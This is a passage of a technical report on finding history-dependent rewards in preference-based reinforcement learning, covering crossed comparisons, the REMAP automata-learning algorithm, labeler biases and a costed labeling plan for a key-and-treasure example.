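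Testing the blocks separately can miss events that matter. Removing one block at a time from the original prefix finds the map and the key if the treasure requires both. If either of two keys is enough, it finds neither, because the other key is still there. Adding one block at a time to a neutral prefix finds both interchangeable keys but misses the map and the key, since neither is enough alone.

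Once the designer has located two events, they can confirm how the events combine by using prefixes that contain only one of them. A rate of 50% means the treasure requires both events, 62% means each contributes half, and 73% means either suffices. Distinguishing 62% from 50% or 73% takes about 130 to 140 labels.

### When two pasts need different memory states

Halving compares versions of one prefix. To find everything in the past that the reward depends on, a designer needs a rule for when two prefixes count as the same past, and automata theory, the study of machines with a limited number of internal states, has one. *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (2025) defines it for a machine that accepts some sequences and rejects others. Two prefixes are equivalent if, whenever the same continuation is added to both, the machine accepts both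 resulting sequences or rejects both.

The same idea applies to rewards, though this adaptation is the report's own. Later rewards depend only on the memory state and on what happens next, so two prefixes need different memory states if any continuation earns a different reward after one than after the other. Otherwise, they can share a memory state. In the key example, entering the treasure zone is a distinguishing continuation and wandering is not.

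Shared-prefix comparisons measure only differences in reward between continuations. To show that two prefixes affect later rewards differently, labelers need a pair of continuations that they would compare differently after each prefix. One such pair is enough, but getting the same answers on a short list of continuations doesn't prove that the prefixes are equivalent. Suppose a brass key and a steel key both make the treasure rewarding, but only the steel key opens a cellar. Labelers who compare reaching the treasure with wandering will give the same answer after either key. The designer would have to include a visit to the cellar to find the difference.

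The rule also works with behavior instead of preferences. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* proves that if an expert acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must lead to different memory states.

### REMAP

In 1987 Dana Angluin turned this rule into $L^*$, an algorithm that recovers an unknown machine by querying a teacher. It keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation, and fills each cell with the value the teacher gives for that combination. REMAP, which Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri introduced in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, instead has the teacher compare two sequences and answer "better", "worse" or "equal".

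A simplified version of the running example has two events, taking the key (K) and entering the treasure zone (T). Once the agent has the key, every entry gives a reward of 1. REMAP compares sequences by the output after their last event, so KT has the value 1 and KTK has the value 0.

REMAP starts by comparing the empty sequence, K, and T. All three have equal value, so it gives them the same symbol, $u$. A one-state machine fits these answers, and REMAP proposes one that always outputs 0. This proposal is an equivalence query, in which the teacher either confirms the machine or supplies a counterexample. The teacher returns the counterexample KT with its true value, 1.

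REMAP adds K and KT to the rows and makes more comparisons. KT is better than the earlier sequences, so it gets a new symbol, $v$. The empty prefix and K have the same entry, $u$, so they appear to be one state. But adding T gives $u$ after the empty prefix and $v$ after K, which is impossible if they are the same state. REMAP therefore adds T as a column to distinguish them.

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by T |
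|---|---|---|
| Empty | $u$ | $u$ |
| K | $u$ | $v$ |
| KT | $v$ | $v$ |

The algorithm also checks each row extended by one more event and merges rows with equal entries. T matches the empty prefix, KK and KTK match K, and KTT matches KT, which leaves three states. Since $v$ is 1 and $u$ is lower, $u$ must be 0, and the teacher confirms the new machine. REMAP needs three states because it attaches outputs to states. If the designer attaches the reward to the step instead, K and KT become the same memory state, because after either one, T gives a reward of 1 and K gives 0. This produces the expected two-state machine, with one state for having the key and one for not having it.

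With a perfect teacher, REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine. If that machine has $n$ states and $q$ possible outputs, REMAP needs at most $n+q-1$ equivalence queries. The limit in this example is four, and REMAP used two. The number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to $mn^2\ln(mn^2)$, where $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample.

Hsiung and his coauthors tested REMAP on 14 tasks in two grid worlds, with a program as the teacher. The exact version always recovered the correct machine. For a table with $N$ different sequences, it made about $0.2114\,N\ln N$ comparisons, or about 1,460 for 1,000 sequences. $L^*$ would need 1,000 direct values for the same table.

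People can't usually confirm that a machine is correct, so in one version of REMAP the teacher tests each proposed machine on random sequences. To have a 95% chance of ending with a machine that is wrong on at most 5% of sequences, the teacher tests 74 sequences for the first proposal and more for each later one. This guarantee covers only the kind of sequences the teacher draws. If the agent reaches the treasure with the key in one sequence in a hundred, a machine that always gives a reward of 0 is wrong on only 1% of them and can easily pass the teacher's tests.

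### Using REMAP's table with human labelers

REMAP assumes a teacher who never contradicts themselves, and its creators leave inconsistent answers to future work. With human labelers, each comparison would need many repetitions. At 35 labels each, 1,460 comparisons take about 51,000 labels, and many answers would still be wrong, since one comparison in twenty between equal sequences would show a difference. A 95% chance of getting every answer right would take about 275 labels per comparison, or 400,000 in total. (These figures are calculated here and assume that unequal sequences differ by 1.)

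The teacher's confirmations have to be reliable too. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), a computer-checked proof of Angluin's algorithm, separately assumes that the teacher confirms only correct machines. If the teacher confirms an incorrect machine, the search ends early.

REMAP also needs a list of possible events. If the list omits the key, the algorithm can't give it a row. *Active Reward Machine Inference* doesn't need this list because it infers which states count as which event, but it learns from an expert's policy instead of comparisons.

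REMAP compares the final outputs of sequences, while labelers who watch a clip judge the sum of its rewards. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) extends the method to sums. With sums, answers of "better" and "worse" may not show whether two steps earn the same reward. Suppose the last step raises one trajectory's total from 3 to 5 and another's from 1 to 2. The first trajectory is better both before and after the last step, and both totals rise. The answers would be the same if the first total rose from 3 to only 4, but then the two last steps would earn the same reward.

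The QUINTIC algorithm guesses which entries are equal and backtracks when a guess fails. It recovered all 25 test machines, but on average it needed at least as many comparisons as REMAP.

Human inconsistency helps here because how often people prefer one option over another measures the size of the difference between them. A designer can therefore use the table without the algorithm. Each row is a prefix, each column is a pair of continuations, and each entry is the log-odds of choosing the first continuation. A crossed comparison is a table with two rows and one column. Prefixes whose rows have similar entries in every column can share a memory state.

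A table with six prefixes as rows and four pairs of continuations as columns needs 1,728 labels at 72 per entry. Comparing every two rows in each column takes 60 tests, so at the 5% significance level about three will show a difference by chance even if no prefix matters. The designer should confirm a difference with new labels before adding a memory state.

### What this implies for clip length

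For REMAP, KT is a sequence of two events, however long the agent waits between them, but a clip has to include the wait. To reveal a memory state, a clip must contain the events that lead to that state and a continuation that distinguishes it from other states. In the running example, the clip must again be at least 31 steps long. If every continuation stops before step 65, the rows with and without the key are identical, and the designer will wrongly merge them.

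When the treasure requires two events, the clip has to reach back to the earlier one. With the map at step 15, the key at step 35 and the treasure at step 65, the clip must span at least 51 steps. A 40-step clip can include the key and the treasure but not the map. Labelers who assume that nothing happened before the clip will then give the treasure a value of 0 with or without the key, so the key will seem irrelevant even though it is in the clip.

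In a simulator, the designer may be able to shorten the wait. *Active Reward Machine Inference* uses a similar idea to prove that histories beyond a certain length add no information. If a history returns to an earlier state with the memory unchanged, removing the loop doesn't affect what follows. The length limit is the number of states times the square of the largest possible number of memory states. For a patrol task with 16 grid cells and four memory states, the limit is 256 steps, but the researchers recovered the reward machine from histories of at most nine steps.

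If the shortest route from the key to the treasure takes 12 steps, 13-step clips of an agent that goes straight there can show the dependence. Such short clips fail if the length of the delay matters, as with a key that works only after 20 steps. The designer should therefore keep some pairs of clips with the original delay.

### Asking labelers for reasons

A labeler who prefers the treasure only after the key may simply be able to say so. The designer can then test the suggested event with one crossed comparison of 144 labels, and fall back on halving if the suggestion is wrong. Ignoring test errors, this costs less on average than halving from the start if suggestions are right more than a third of the time. (The calculation is made here: 144 labels plus 432 after a wrong suggestion, against 432.)

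Researchers have mostly used reasons for a different purpose. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot. Labelers chose a trajectory and marked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. Some versions also had a smoothing penalty, which discourages large or rapidly changing rewards. The robot then trained on the task's own reward plus the learned reward, at one of two weights. These are the shares of runs in which it reached the goal safely:

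| Reward model learned from | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Choices, with smoothing penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoothing penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Reasons helped, but the smoothing penalty alone helped more. At the higher weight, adding reasons to the penalty made the robot less successful. The study can't show whether reasons help locate an earlier event, because its tags describe qualities of the path and its reward model scores each step separately. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also combines comparisons with reasons and assumes a Markov reward.

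For a history-dependent reward, the designer could ask labelers which moment decided their choice. They may name whatever was most noticeable, so their answers are only suggestions to test. The attention weights of Preference Transformer are also suggestions that need testing.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses questions better suited to event histories, such as whether something required is missing or events happen in the wrong order. Roy and Huang's program looks for a rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable sequences, such as "a delivery follows every pickup". With a simulated teacher, correct hints reduced the number of sequences to label by up to 16%.

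Wrong hints did no lasting harm when the program used them only to decide which rules to consider first, but when it used them to exclude rules, a wrong hint could exclude the right one. Designers should likewise use labelers' reasons only to choose what to test first.

### Choosing questions by disagreement

A designer with several candidate explanations can use fewer labels by choosing cases where the explanations disagree. Roy and Huang's program keeps a list of every rule, up to a certain size, that fits the labels so far. It picks two rules and constructs a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects, which the teacher then labels. Each label eliminates at least one rule. Across 36 target rules, including tasks with a key and a door, the program always found the right rule when it compared all the remaining candidates. After ten initial sequences, it needed an average of 6.2 more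 when it could construct any sequence, and 2.5 more when the sequence had to be possible in a given environment.

*Active Reward Machine Inference* reports that choosing which pairs of histories to ask about worked much better than picking pairs at random. In a task of picking up and dropping off goods, more than 150,000 candidate machines fitted the expert's behavior after histories of up to three steps. The program kept 10,000 of these candidates and looked for pairs of longer histories on which the candidates split about evenly. With 100 candidates sampled to choose the questions, the program found the correct machine in all 15 trials by the time histories reached 12 steps. Random pairs had ruled out almost no candidates at 20 steps.

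Both methods can fail if the true explanation isn't among the candidates. Roy and Huang guarantee success only when the candidates include the right rule, and in their experiments the rule's size was known to within one.

Suppose a designer trains five Markov reward models on equal numbers of comparisons after the prefixes with and without the key. Labelers choose the treasure 73% of the time after the prefix with the key and 50% of the time after the one without it. A Markov model has to predict the same rate after both prefixes, so all five models predict about 62%, which is wrong in both cases. Because the models agree, a program that looks for disagreement will select other comparisons, and more labels of the same kind will only make the models agree more closely. Five models that use only the latest 20 steps would fail in the same way, because the key comes 30 steps before the treasure.

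To avoid this, the designer can include a model with a longer memory among the candidates and set aside some labels for crossed comparisons that don't depend on the models' disagreement. Comparing predictions with the labelers' actual choices separately for each prefix also helps, because the 62% average over both prefixes matches the models' predictions exactly.

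## Checking a positive or a null result, with a complete plan

Labelers may choose the treasure 73% of the time after one prefix and 50% after another even if the reward is Markov. They may also choose it equally often after both prefixes even if the reward depends heavily on the key. A designer should rule out other explanations for either result before deciding whether to add a memory state.

### False signs of history dependence

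Small changes to the crossed comparison separate most false signs from a real dependence. The designer can hide the prefix and show only the continuations, as the agent performed them after each prefix. Another option is to attach identical footage of the continuations to both prefixes. The treasure can also give way to a coin that is worth 1 whatever happened earlier. The table gives the fate of the gap between 73% and 50% under each change. (It is worked out here and assumes that nobody can see the key once the agent has picked it up.)

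| Cause of the gap | Prefix hidden | Identical footage | Coin instead of treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treasure needs the key | Disappears | Remains | Disappears |
| The recorded state omits something visible | Remains | Disappears | Depends on what is missing |
| The states differ at the fork | Remains | Disappears | Depends on the difference |
| Labelers are less careful after one prefix | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
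| Labelers respond less to large totals | Disappears | Remains | Remains |

Suppose a lamp turns green at step 40 in the runs with the key, and the treasure gives a reward only while the lamp is green. Labelers see the lamp, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. The reward depends only on the present, yet identical recorded steps get different labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such a variable hidden context. In one of its examples, a user's feedback depends on their income, which the learning algorithm never observes. Adding the lamp's color to the state fixes the problem, and the color belongs there because the agent needs to know it too.

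The labeler's identity is also hidden context. If one team judges the recordings with the key and another judges those without, a difference in taste between the teams looks like an effect of the key. Under a Markov reward, each person has the same preference rate after both prefixes, so randomly assigning people to prefixes solves the problem. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that a labeler's identity persists from one answer to the next, which models that average over it separately at each state fail to capture. The designer should therefore store an anonymous labeler code with every label.

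Unequal states at the fork are easy to overlook because each pair can look fair on its own. Nayak and colleagues had labelers compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. Matching the clips within each pair is enough for an ordinary comparison, but in a crossed comparison the two pairs must also match each other. In a simulator, the designer can check this by comparing the saved states variable by variable, which requires no labels.

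When labelers answer carelessly after a dull or confusing prefix, every rate moves toward 50%. If they choose the coin 73% of the time after one prefix and 62% after the other, about 47% of the answers after the second prefix are random. They would also choose a treasure that never needed the key 62% of the time after the second prefix. If they choose it 50% of the time, carelessness explains only part of the gap. Backward extension is more prone to this problem than a crossed comparison, because its clips get longer as the starting step moves back.

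Diminishing sensitivity means that the same reward seems smaller when the total is already large. For example, a labeler might judge by the square root of the total reward. After a prefix that earned nothing, a treasure worth 1 raises the score from 0 to 1, and the labeler chooses it 73% of the time. After a prefix with eight coins, the treasure raises the score from 2.83 to 3, and the labeler chooses it 54% of the time. Giving both prefixes the same number of coins removes this gap, but not a gap caused by carelessness.

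This last case may not be a false sign. A ninth coin may really be worth less than a first, in which case the reward does depend on history. We can't tell from the labels whether the person values later coins less or has merely stopped paying attention to large numbers. The difference matters little if actions have deterministic outcomes, because the trajectory with the largest total also has the largest square root. It matters more in a random environment, where an agent trained on the square root would avoid gambles that an agent trained on the total would take.

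Like carelessness, diminishing sensitivity can't make the majority reverse, since it leaves the larger total on top.

### Labelers who look ahead

Labelers who judge regret count the value of the states where a recording starts and ends. Knox and colleagues found good evidence that people do this in their grid-world delivery task. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people and found that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the vehicle's prospects more. The clips were about three steps long, so most of the task lay beyond the end of the clip, and the effect may be weaker in whole trajectories.

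The proof that a Markov reward gives equal rates after both prefixes also covers these labelers, so they can't cause a false positive in a crossed comparison. Writing out the end values shows that their estimates of future reward don't even have to be correct. Suppose outcomes are deterministic and the continuations $a$ and $b$ end in states $e_a$ and $e_b$. The start value cancels within each pair, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note for any two clips with the same start, and so does the prefix's reward. The two recordings then differ by

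$$C(a)+V^*(e_a)-C(b)-V^*(e_b)$$

This difference is the same after both prefixes, so it cancels when the designer subtracts one pair's log-odds from the other's. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, a labeler may wrongly believe that an agent leaving the left edge of a grid reappears on the right. This mistake also cancels if the estimate depends only on the end state.

The value labelers add for what they expect after a clip ends doesn't cancel if the prefix changes those expectations. Assmus and colleagues suggest that people learn how an agent behaves by watching it, and extrapolate. Suppose continuation $a$ ends beside a coin and $b$ ends far from it. Labelers who have watched a skillful prefix expect the agent to collect the coin, so they add 1 to the value of $a$. After a clumsy prefix, they add only 0.3. The contrast between the two prefixes is then 0.7, even though the reward is Markov.

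When the reward does depend on history, the value of a state depends on the memory as well, and labelers may value the key before the agent uses it. Two versions of the key example, both worked out here, have opposite results:

- The recordings stop at step 64. Continuation $a$ ends beside the treasure zone, and $b$ ends too far away to reach it in time. With the key, $a$ is worth 1 to a labeler who looks ahead, so the contrast is 1 before any reward has been paid. A model that assumes partial return would then reward the approach to the treasure.
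- The recordings stop at step 80, and the treasure pays only once. In $a$ the agent has already entered the zone. In $b$ it has wandered but can still get there. With the key, the labeler values both at 1 and the contrast is 0, so the dependence disappears.

Running every recording to the end of the episode avoids all of these problems, because there is no later reward to anticipate.

Stopping early can also damage the trained agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies labelers who compare single steps from the same state and count the reward they expect later. If the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is each state's long-run value plus a constant. In the paper's example, an agent must pass through a state with a reward of −1 to reach a prize, then wait a long time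 for another chance. With a prize of 20 and an average wait of 100 steps, the best policy earns about 0.19 per step (calculated for this report). If the learned reward for the −1 state is just 1, the agent stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step. Likewise, an agent rewarded at every step for holding an unused key would have a reason not to use it.

### Labels that depend on what happens next

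A reward model that reads the whole clip may beat a Markov model because labelers judge a step by what followed it. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that turns out well 10% of the time and badly 90% of the time. Their small dataset has three comparisons in which a lucky gamble wins and one in which an unlucky gamble loses to the safe action. They fitted a Markov model 500 times. Every fit predicted the labels perfectly, but almost half rated the gamble above the safe action.

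The method lets the reward for a step depend on a limited number of later steps, then averages over the futures that are likely in a large set of unlabeled recordings. Most gambles fail in those recordings, so a gamble gets a low reward. With human labels, agents trained this way scored 104.0 on one dataset of a hopping robot, compared with 86.3 for a Markov reward and 78.7 for Preference Transformer. On one walking dataset, the Markov reward did better, 69.5 to 64.1. Letting the reward depend on more later steps generally improved results up to a point, after which they fluctuated or declined.

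Rewarding the key when treasure follows and rewarding the treasure when a key came earlier give every recording the same total. The interaction contrast is 1 in both cases, so a designer can't use it to decide which step should get the reward. The choice still affects the agent's behavior. As an invented example, suppose the method of Gao and colleagues assigns the whole reward to taking the key when treasure follows, and treasure follows in 30% of the recorded runs with a key. After averaging, taking the key earns 0.3 and entering the treasure zone earns nothing, so the agent would fetch the key and then have no reason to use it. A designer who has found a contrast should therefore give the reward to the treasure, and give the agent the memory it needs to earn it.

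### Why a real dependence can go unnoticed

Labelers can only respond to a prefix they remember. If they forget the key and assume there was none, they choose the treasure 50% of the time after both prefixes. If they assume the agent has a key because it heads straight for the treasure, they choose it 73% of the time after both. Neither mistake can be identified from these rates alone, because labelers would also choose the treasure 50% of the time if it never gave a reward and 73% of the time if it always did. Asking labelers after they choose whether they remember the agent having a key is more informative.

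A positive control tests the whole procedure. The designer adds a rule that labelers know, for example that a badge collected early makes a later flag worth 2 instead of 0, and runs a crossed comparison on it. Detecting an effect of 2 takes only about 27 labels per prefix. If the effect doesn't appear, labelers aren't using the prefix, and a null result for the key means very little.

Another possibility is that none of the continuations involve the dependence. For example, the key might open only a cellar, while labelers choose between finding treasure and wandering. No list of continuations can rule this out completely, but the designer can choose ones that the trained agent will face.

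The remaining cause is too few labels. Suppose 72 people judge each pair and choose the treasure 52% of the time after the key and 50% without it. The estimated effect is 0.08, with a 95% interval from about −0.57 to 0.73. That interval includes 0.5, an effect that may be large enough to change what the agent should do.

Ruling out an effect takes more labels than detecting one of the same size. If the key really has no effect and both rates are near 50%, a designer needs about 84 labels per prefix for an 80% chance that the whole interval lies between −1 and 1. For −0.5 to 0.5 the number is 336, and for −0.25 to 0.25 it is about 1,345. (These counts are calculated here for independent labels.)

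"The reward doesn't depend on history" is therefore never the right wording for a null result. A better report would read as follows:

> We compared prefixes from 40 runs in which the agent either took a key or walked past it, 30 steps before it reached the treasure. With 336 labels per prefix, taking the key changed the log-odds of choosing treasure over wandering by 0.04 (95% interval −0.26 to 0.34). An effect that moves the preference rate from 50% to more than 58% is unlikely. We did not test other events, lags or continuations.

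The report should also give the recall score and the result of the positive control.

### Teaching labelers how to judge

Several of these problems come from labelers who don't judge the way the analysis assumes. Experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an idea of how far a designer can change this. The researchers taught people the rewards in the delivery task, so they knew how an error-free labeler would answer under each preference model. In the training experiment, people learned to calculate partial return or regret and then practiced on 18 pairs. They got no guidance on the first six and feedback on the next six. Before the last six, the researchers told them how not to judge. For example, they told the partial-return group not to favor a path for its future prospects. Each person then labeled 50 pairs of clips of up to three steps.

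Another experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points toward partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points toward regret. These are the shares of answers that matched the intended model, in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence:

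| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Training helped more than a new question, at least for partial return. In a version of the task with random outcomes, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people count the reward they could expect after the clip, but it moved them significantly toward regret instead.

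The groups were small, and the researchers excluded many people for poor understanding or inattention. In the same-task training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. In the question experiment, they removed 33 of 60. Even after training, about a quarter of the answers in the same task went against the intended model. People trained on partial return also reported agreeing with their rule less often than people trained on regret did, averaging 4.2 versus 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

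These results suggest giving labelers practice with feedback on accounting for the unseen past, instead of a single line of instructions. The practice should use a different task so that it doesn't give away the key. An earlier event, such as buying a ticket before boarding a train, should matter in some practice pairs and not in others. If it matters in every pair, labelers may learn to expect a dependence everywhere.

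To check whether the instruction worked, the designer can tell one group that the episode begins with the clip and another that the agent has already collected everything it needs. Both groups compare steps 51 to 80 of the key run with a clip of wandering. If they follow the instructions, the first group chooses the treasure 50% of the time and the second 73%, a difference that takes 144 labels to detect. If both groups choose it about 60% of the time, they are guessing what happened before the clip, whatever they were told.

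### A complete plan for the key example

The designer in this plan suspects that the treasure's value depends on something earlier, but doesn't know about the key. The designer has a simulator that can produce many runs with the same timing but different details.

| Stage | Labels | Minutes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction, training and screening | None | 980 | 30 of 49 people remain |
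| Recall and instruction tests | 344 | 78 | Good recall; 50% and 73% |
| Backward extension | 1,620 | 182 | Jump between starting steps 41 and 31 |
| Crossed comparison | 352 | 94 | 62% and 38% |
| Halving | 432 | 115 | Taking the key, in steps 34 to 35 |
| Bridging comparison | 130 | 35 | 50% |
| Held-out long trajectories | 244 | 65 | 73% and 50% |
| Total | 3,122 | 1,549 | |

The total is about 26 hours of people's time, or about $390 at $15 an hour, the rate Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed for. Nearly two-thirds of the time goes to preparing people, including those the designer later excludes.

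Ten of the 30 people take only the recall and instruction tests, so that questions about early events don't influence the main labels. They answer 200 recall questions and give 144 labels for the instruction test. The other 20 do everything else, about 139 labels and 25 minutes each.

Backward extension uses 135 labels for each of its 12 comparisons. It points to steps 31 to 40 and puts the effect at roughly 1. With this many comparisons, one jump may well be due to chance, so the next stage uses new runs and new labels.

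For the crossed comparison, the designer keeps steps 31 to 40 in one prefix and replaces them with wandering in the other. A mud penalty of 0.5 on the treasure route, half the estimated effect, should make the majority preference reverse between the two prefixes. With 176 labels per prefix, a reversal rules out carelessness and diminishing sensitivity. Using identical footage and comparing the saved states deals with the other false signs. If no reversal appears, the designer collects 144 more labels on the coin to check whether labelers treat the two prefixes differently in general.

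Halving then narrows the block from ten steps to five, and from five to two, with everything else in the prefix kept neutral. In the last comparison, the agent follows the same path but leaves the key on the floor. Each of these three stages takes 144 labels. If neither half produces a preference in the first round, the treasure's reward probably also depends on an event outside the block, and the search has to widen.

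In the bridging comparison, wandering follows both prefixes. With 130 labels, this comparison has a good chance of detecting a key that is worth 0.5 or −0.5 on its own.

The final check uses whole trajectories that were not used to fit the reward model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also compares full trajectories in its simulations, even though this makes credit assignment harder, because adding up rewards is a questionable model of how people judge short clips. That difficulty doesn't matter in a final check, where the designer only compares predictions with answers.

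Of the 244 held-out pairs, 144 compare treasure with wandering, half of them with the key and half without. A model with the right memory state predicts that treasure is preferred 73% of the time with the key and 50% without it, while a Markov model predicts about 62% in both cases. The other 100 pairs are random. They are too few to reveal a small error, but if the model does badly on one kind of trajectory, the designer knows where to search next.

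These numbers assume an effect of 1, a single earlier event, independent labels and good memory. They are based on a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, except where a stage has its own target. Comparing 25-step clips takes four seconds, longer clips take proportionally more, and shorter ones take no less. Each recall question takes 20 seconds. The 20 minutes of preparation per person is a guess based on the payments made by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who allowed about half an hour for a session with training and about 15 minutes for one without. The share of people who remain after screening comes from their training experiment.

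The plan is most sensitive to labelers' memory. If they remember the key only 60% of the time, the main stages need about 7,800 labels instead of 2,778, and the mud penalty should fall to about 0.3. After the recall test, the designer will know how often labelers remember the key, before paying for the main stages. The budget covers only finding and checking the dependence, so training the full reward model will require additional labels.
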